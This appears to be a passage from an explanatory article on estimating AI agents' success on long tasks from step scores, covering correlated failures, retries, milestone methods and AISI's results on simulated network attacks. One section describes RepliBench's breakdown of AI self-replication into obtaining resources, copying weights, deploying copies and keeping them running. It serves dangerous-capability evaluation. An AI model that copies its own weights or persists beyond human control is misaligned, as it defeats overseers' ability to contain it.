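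The second explanation can also account for a large gap between predicted and actual success. Suppose an agent understands the task in half of all runs and gets every step right, while in the other half it misunderstands something and gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average is 95% per step, so the product rule predicts 19% success over 32 steps. Its actual success rate is about 52%, because it succeeds in every run where it understands the task and in about 3% of the others.

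Failures can also be linked in the opposite way, so that each of two steps succeeds only when the other fails. The whole task then never succeeds, even if the product of the steps' success rates is high. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence estimates for single steps therefore don't combine into an accurate estimate for a whole run. In their tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, errors within a run were linked.

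If the evaluator knows nothing about how failures are linked, the success rates of the steps still set limits:

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{whole task}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

The whole task can't succeed more often than its weakest step, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. For 32 steps at 98% each, the whole task's success rate must be between 36% and 98%. At 95% per step, the failure rates add up to 160%, so the lower limit is zero.

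Published papers disagree about whether the product rule usually overestimates or underestimates success on the whole task. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that success can exceed the product when failures cluster in certain sessions, as in the example with good and bad runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives a formula in which linked failures push success below the product, but a simple case contradicts it. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, the whole task succeeds 90% of the time, while the product rule gives 81% and the formula gives at most about 75%.

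The success rate on a long task can also be lower than the product of its step scores because tests of single steps usually start from a clean state. In a real run, the agent has to work with its own untidy files, half-correct notes and long history, which may make each step harder than it was in the test.

### Retries, recovery and other routes

An agent that can try each step up to $r$ times succeeds on the whole task with probability

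$$\left[1 - (1-p)^r\right]^n,$$

a formula that *Grounded Scaling* uses for agents with retries. With two tries per step, a 95% success rate becomes 99.75%, and success over 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. This assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed, that a failure does no lasting damage, and that the second try has the same chance as the first. If all the steps share one budget for retries, a longer task also leaves fewer of them for each step.

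An agent may also notice a mistake later and repair it. If it repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective success rate per step is $p + (1-p)c$. For example, repairing 60% of mistakes raises a 95% success rate per step to 98%, which gives a 52% chance of success on a 32-step task.

Good evidence on how often agents recover is hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When an agent or a tool did notice a problem, the response never removed the error. However, runs in which agents repaired their mistake would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the study shows how recovery fails but can't be used to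 estimate $c$.

It also gives a reason to doubt that retries are independent. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would probably have followed again.

The product rule also assumes that there is only one route to the goal. If an agent has time to try two independent routes that each work 20% of the time, it will succeed 36% of the time. An evaluator who tests the steps of only one route would report 20%.

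### Milestones and expert help

Google DeepMind researchers proposed two ways to estimate a model's chance of success on tasks where it rarely succeeds in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024). Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but evaluators still face the problem the methods were meant to solve.

The *milestone method* divides a task into milestones $M_1, \dots, M_n$ that the agent must reach in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had just completed the earlier ones, counts how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the results:

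$$P(\text{whole task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance of reaching a milestone *given* that the agent has reached the one before. The steps therefore don't have to be independent in general, but the starting states must resemble those the agent would reach by itself.

Suppose an agent reaches three milestones 40%, 25% and 10% of the time. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1%. In 100 complete runs, an evaluator would expect one success and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. With 100 attempts at each milestone instead, the evaluator would expect 40, 25 and 10 successes. This reduces the typical error of the whole-task estimate from about 1 percentage point to 0.4, and uses roughly the same amount of compute if the three parts are equally long.

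*Expert best-of-N* is for tasks that the agent can't finish even in parts. At each step, the agent produces $N$ possible next actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking number $i$ on the list counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Over $k$ steps, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

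$$P(\text{whole task}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

If the expert picks the first action at step one, the third at step two and the second at step three, the help amounts to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 ≈ 7.2 bits. The estimated chance of success is then 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

This method can underestimate success because it counts one bit even for an easy step. If almost any action would make progress, the expert picks the first one and the estimate still falls by half. Ten such steps would reduce it to about one in a thousand, although the agent might succeed nearly every time.

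### How well the two methods predicted success

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as fixing a program and then using its output in a calculation. They used GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. They started each attempt at a later milestone from a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous milestone.

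They scored the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order. Outcome grading required only the right final answer. Five of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
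| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Volume of a gas | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method predicted the strict results well, with only one of ten tasks outside its margin of error. But it underestimated the outcome score on every task, and on seven of the ten the outcome score was above the margin of error. Two of those seven were close enough that chance in the 100 complete runs could explain them. The method failed much more clearly on the scavenger hunt and the gas problem, with gaps of 40 and 35 points.

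Højmark and colleagues explain that fixed milestones cover only some of the ways to succeed. An agent may do the parts in a different order or use a different method. It could also reach a milestone without submitting the intermediate answer correctly, which strict grading would count as a failure. The researchers chose tasks with a clear sequence, which favoured the milestone method, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

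Expert best-of-N did much worse. On the doubling task, it estimated a success rate of 0.4% when the true rate was 96%. Each first pick counts as one bit, which halves the estimate, so first picks at all eight of the task's milestones give 1/256, or 0.4%. This probably explains the whole error. The method used only three runs per task, and the researchers left out runs that failed even with the expert's help. Leaving out failures should raise the estimates, but they were still too low on every task.

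Underestimates are the more dangerous error when the purpose is to show that a model *can't* do something harmful. But the agent succeeded at least a quarter of the time on nine of the ten tasks under outcome grading, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods perform when success is very rare, which is the case they were designed for.

### What a record of failures can rule out

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method for estimating how many attempts at a real task are covered by a record in which the agent fails every milestone attempt. That number depends heavily on whether a failure sends the agent back to the beginning.

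Let $p$ be the chance of passing each of $k$ milestones and $B$ the total number of attempts at milestones. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is roughly

$$B\,p^k \ \text{ if each failure erases all progress,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \ \text{ if the agent keeps its progress.}$$

The agent needs $k$ successes in a row unless its progress is saved, in which case it needs only $k$ in total and extra attempts help much more.

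They apply this to a task from the DeepMind study in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. With forty failures and no successes, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on the success rate per milestone is about 8.8%. Given that bound, the chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure erases progress, but for only up to ten if the agent keeps its progress.

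These limits depend on conditions that the tests don't check. The agent must have no other route and must not skip milestones. Its chance of passing a milestone in real use must never exceed its chance from the prepared starting state, even after it has learned from earlier attempts. Højmark and colleagues' results show how easily the first condition can fail. The method can show how much a safety claim depends on what happens after a failure, but it can't replace complete runs.

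### A 32-step task in practice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on both narrow security tasks and a long simulated attack, so parts can be compared with a whole. The simulation, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps in a small company network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

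If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 30% success rate on the whole task corresponds to 96.3% per step, and 60% corresponds to 98.4%. Most narrow tests are too small to detect that difference. With only ten attempts at the whole task, chance could also easily explain a change from three successes to six. AISI's other simulation, *Cooling Tower*, gives better evidence of a real improvement, because the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never finished it.

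The average number of completed steps is a poor measure of how often a model finishes. An average of 16 could mean that every run stops halfway, or that half the runs finish and the rest fail at the first step. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, an average of 16 would imply finishing about 22% of the time, and an average of 22 would imply about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, but it may already have had some chance of finishing. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, so the 22% estimate remains possible.

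Scores on the narrow tasks were much higher. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, while the steps of *The Last Ones* average less than 40 minutes. The length of the steps therefore can't explain why the models often failed to finish *The Last Ones*. They may have had trouble keeping track of the whole operation, or a few of the steps may need skills that the narrow tasks don't test.

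AISI also set different token budgets, allowing 2.5 million tokens for each narrow task and up to 100 million for the simulation. More tokens let an agent try again after getting stuck. Without the 2.5 million cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt too. In the simulation, models completed more steps as the budget grew, with no sign of a limit at 100 million tokens. According to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart, newer models also got further on the same budget.

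An early obstacle can hide what a model can do later in a task. The first version of Mythos Preview failed *Cooling Tower*, which simulates an industrial control system, after getting stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some runs after the obstacle would test the later part.

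Even a complete success is limited evidence of what a model could do to a real network. The simulated networks had weak security, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### A threat split into components

Some threats are too dangerous or too complicated to test as a whole. AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 to detect AI systems' emerging ability to replicate themselves without human help. The benchmark divides this threat into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, starting the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there.

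High scores on all four components would show that the model can usually do each one in the form tested, but not that it could plan the whole operation, carry passwords and files correctly from one stage to the next, or recover when one stage undoes another. Test environments are also simpler than the real world, where people may notice and intervene. And the list of components could be missing something the real task needs.

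The estimate also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or over several attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of four components at least once in ten attempts. Its success rate per attempt is then only about 6.7%, and the product of four such rates is about 1 in 50,000. If the agent can save its progress and try each component ten times, the product rises to about 6%. The same scores can therefore support very different conclusions about the threat.

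A low score on one component can be more informative than high scores on the rest, because a model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes a necessary component. This argument fails if the model can get around the component, a person can do that part for it, or better prompts and tools would raise the score. An evaluator who relies on one weak component to argue that a model is safe should put the most effort into testing that component.

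### From parts to a range

Suppose an agent must find the right sales files, clean the data, calculate monthly totals, and send a report. The evaluator first *maps the task* by writing down its parts, what each part passes to the next, any other routes to the goal, and which failures the agent can undo. Watching a few complete runs before finalizing the map helps catch missing steps, such as choosing the right recipient for the report.

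The evaluator should next test each part from a prepared starting state, with the same tools as in the full task and a realistic share of its token budget. The estimate should use the success rate for one attempt, because best-of-five scores hide most of the difference in reliability that a long task would reveal. In Wan and colleagues' tests, every model solved between 85% and 92% of all tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share that a model solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

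Suppose the agent succeeds in 48, 45, 47 and 49 of 50 attempts at the four parts. If failures on the parts are independent, it should succeed on the whole task about 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.98 ≈ 80% of the time. Even if the failures are linked, the success rate should be between 78% and 90%, as long as the agent does as well on each part inside the task as it does on that part alone.

To check that condition, the evaluator can *test the joins* by letting the agent do two neighbouring parts in a row, so that the second part starts from the agent's own work:

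| Parts | Expected from the separate scores | Observed in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Find files, then clean data | 86% | 80% |
| Clean data, then calculate | 85% | 60% |
| Calculate, then send report | 92% | 92% |

The first difference could be due to chance, but the second is too large. Perhaps the agent cleans the data well enough to pass the check but leaves dates in a format that causes errors in its later calculation. After cleaning the data itself, it calculates correctly only 0.60/0.90 ≈ 67% of the time, instead of 94%. Using the results for pairs lowers the estimate for the whole task to about 52%.

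Some *end-to-end tests* are still necessary, because some problems may appear only after three or four parts in sequence. Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 20 complete runs, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 68%. This whole interval is below the 78% minimum calculated from the separate scores. Linked failures can't explain this, so either the parts are harder inside the task or the map is missing something. A result above the weakest part's score would suggest that the agent retried, recovered from errors or took another route.

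The evaluator can then *state a range with its assumptions*. Here, they could fairly say that the agent succeeds in roughly 25% to 70% of single attempts, most likely about half, given these tools, this token budget and files similar to those in the test. The report should also give the estimate from the separate parts and explain why it was too high.

If 30 complete runs all fail, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 10%. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. For a dangerous task, the evaluator should therefore state how many attempts the estimate covers and whether the agent can keep its progress between them. The evaluator shouldn't use a product of milestone scores as the upper end of the range without good reason to believe that no other route to success exists.
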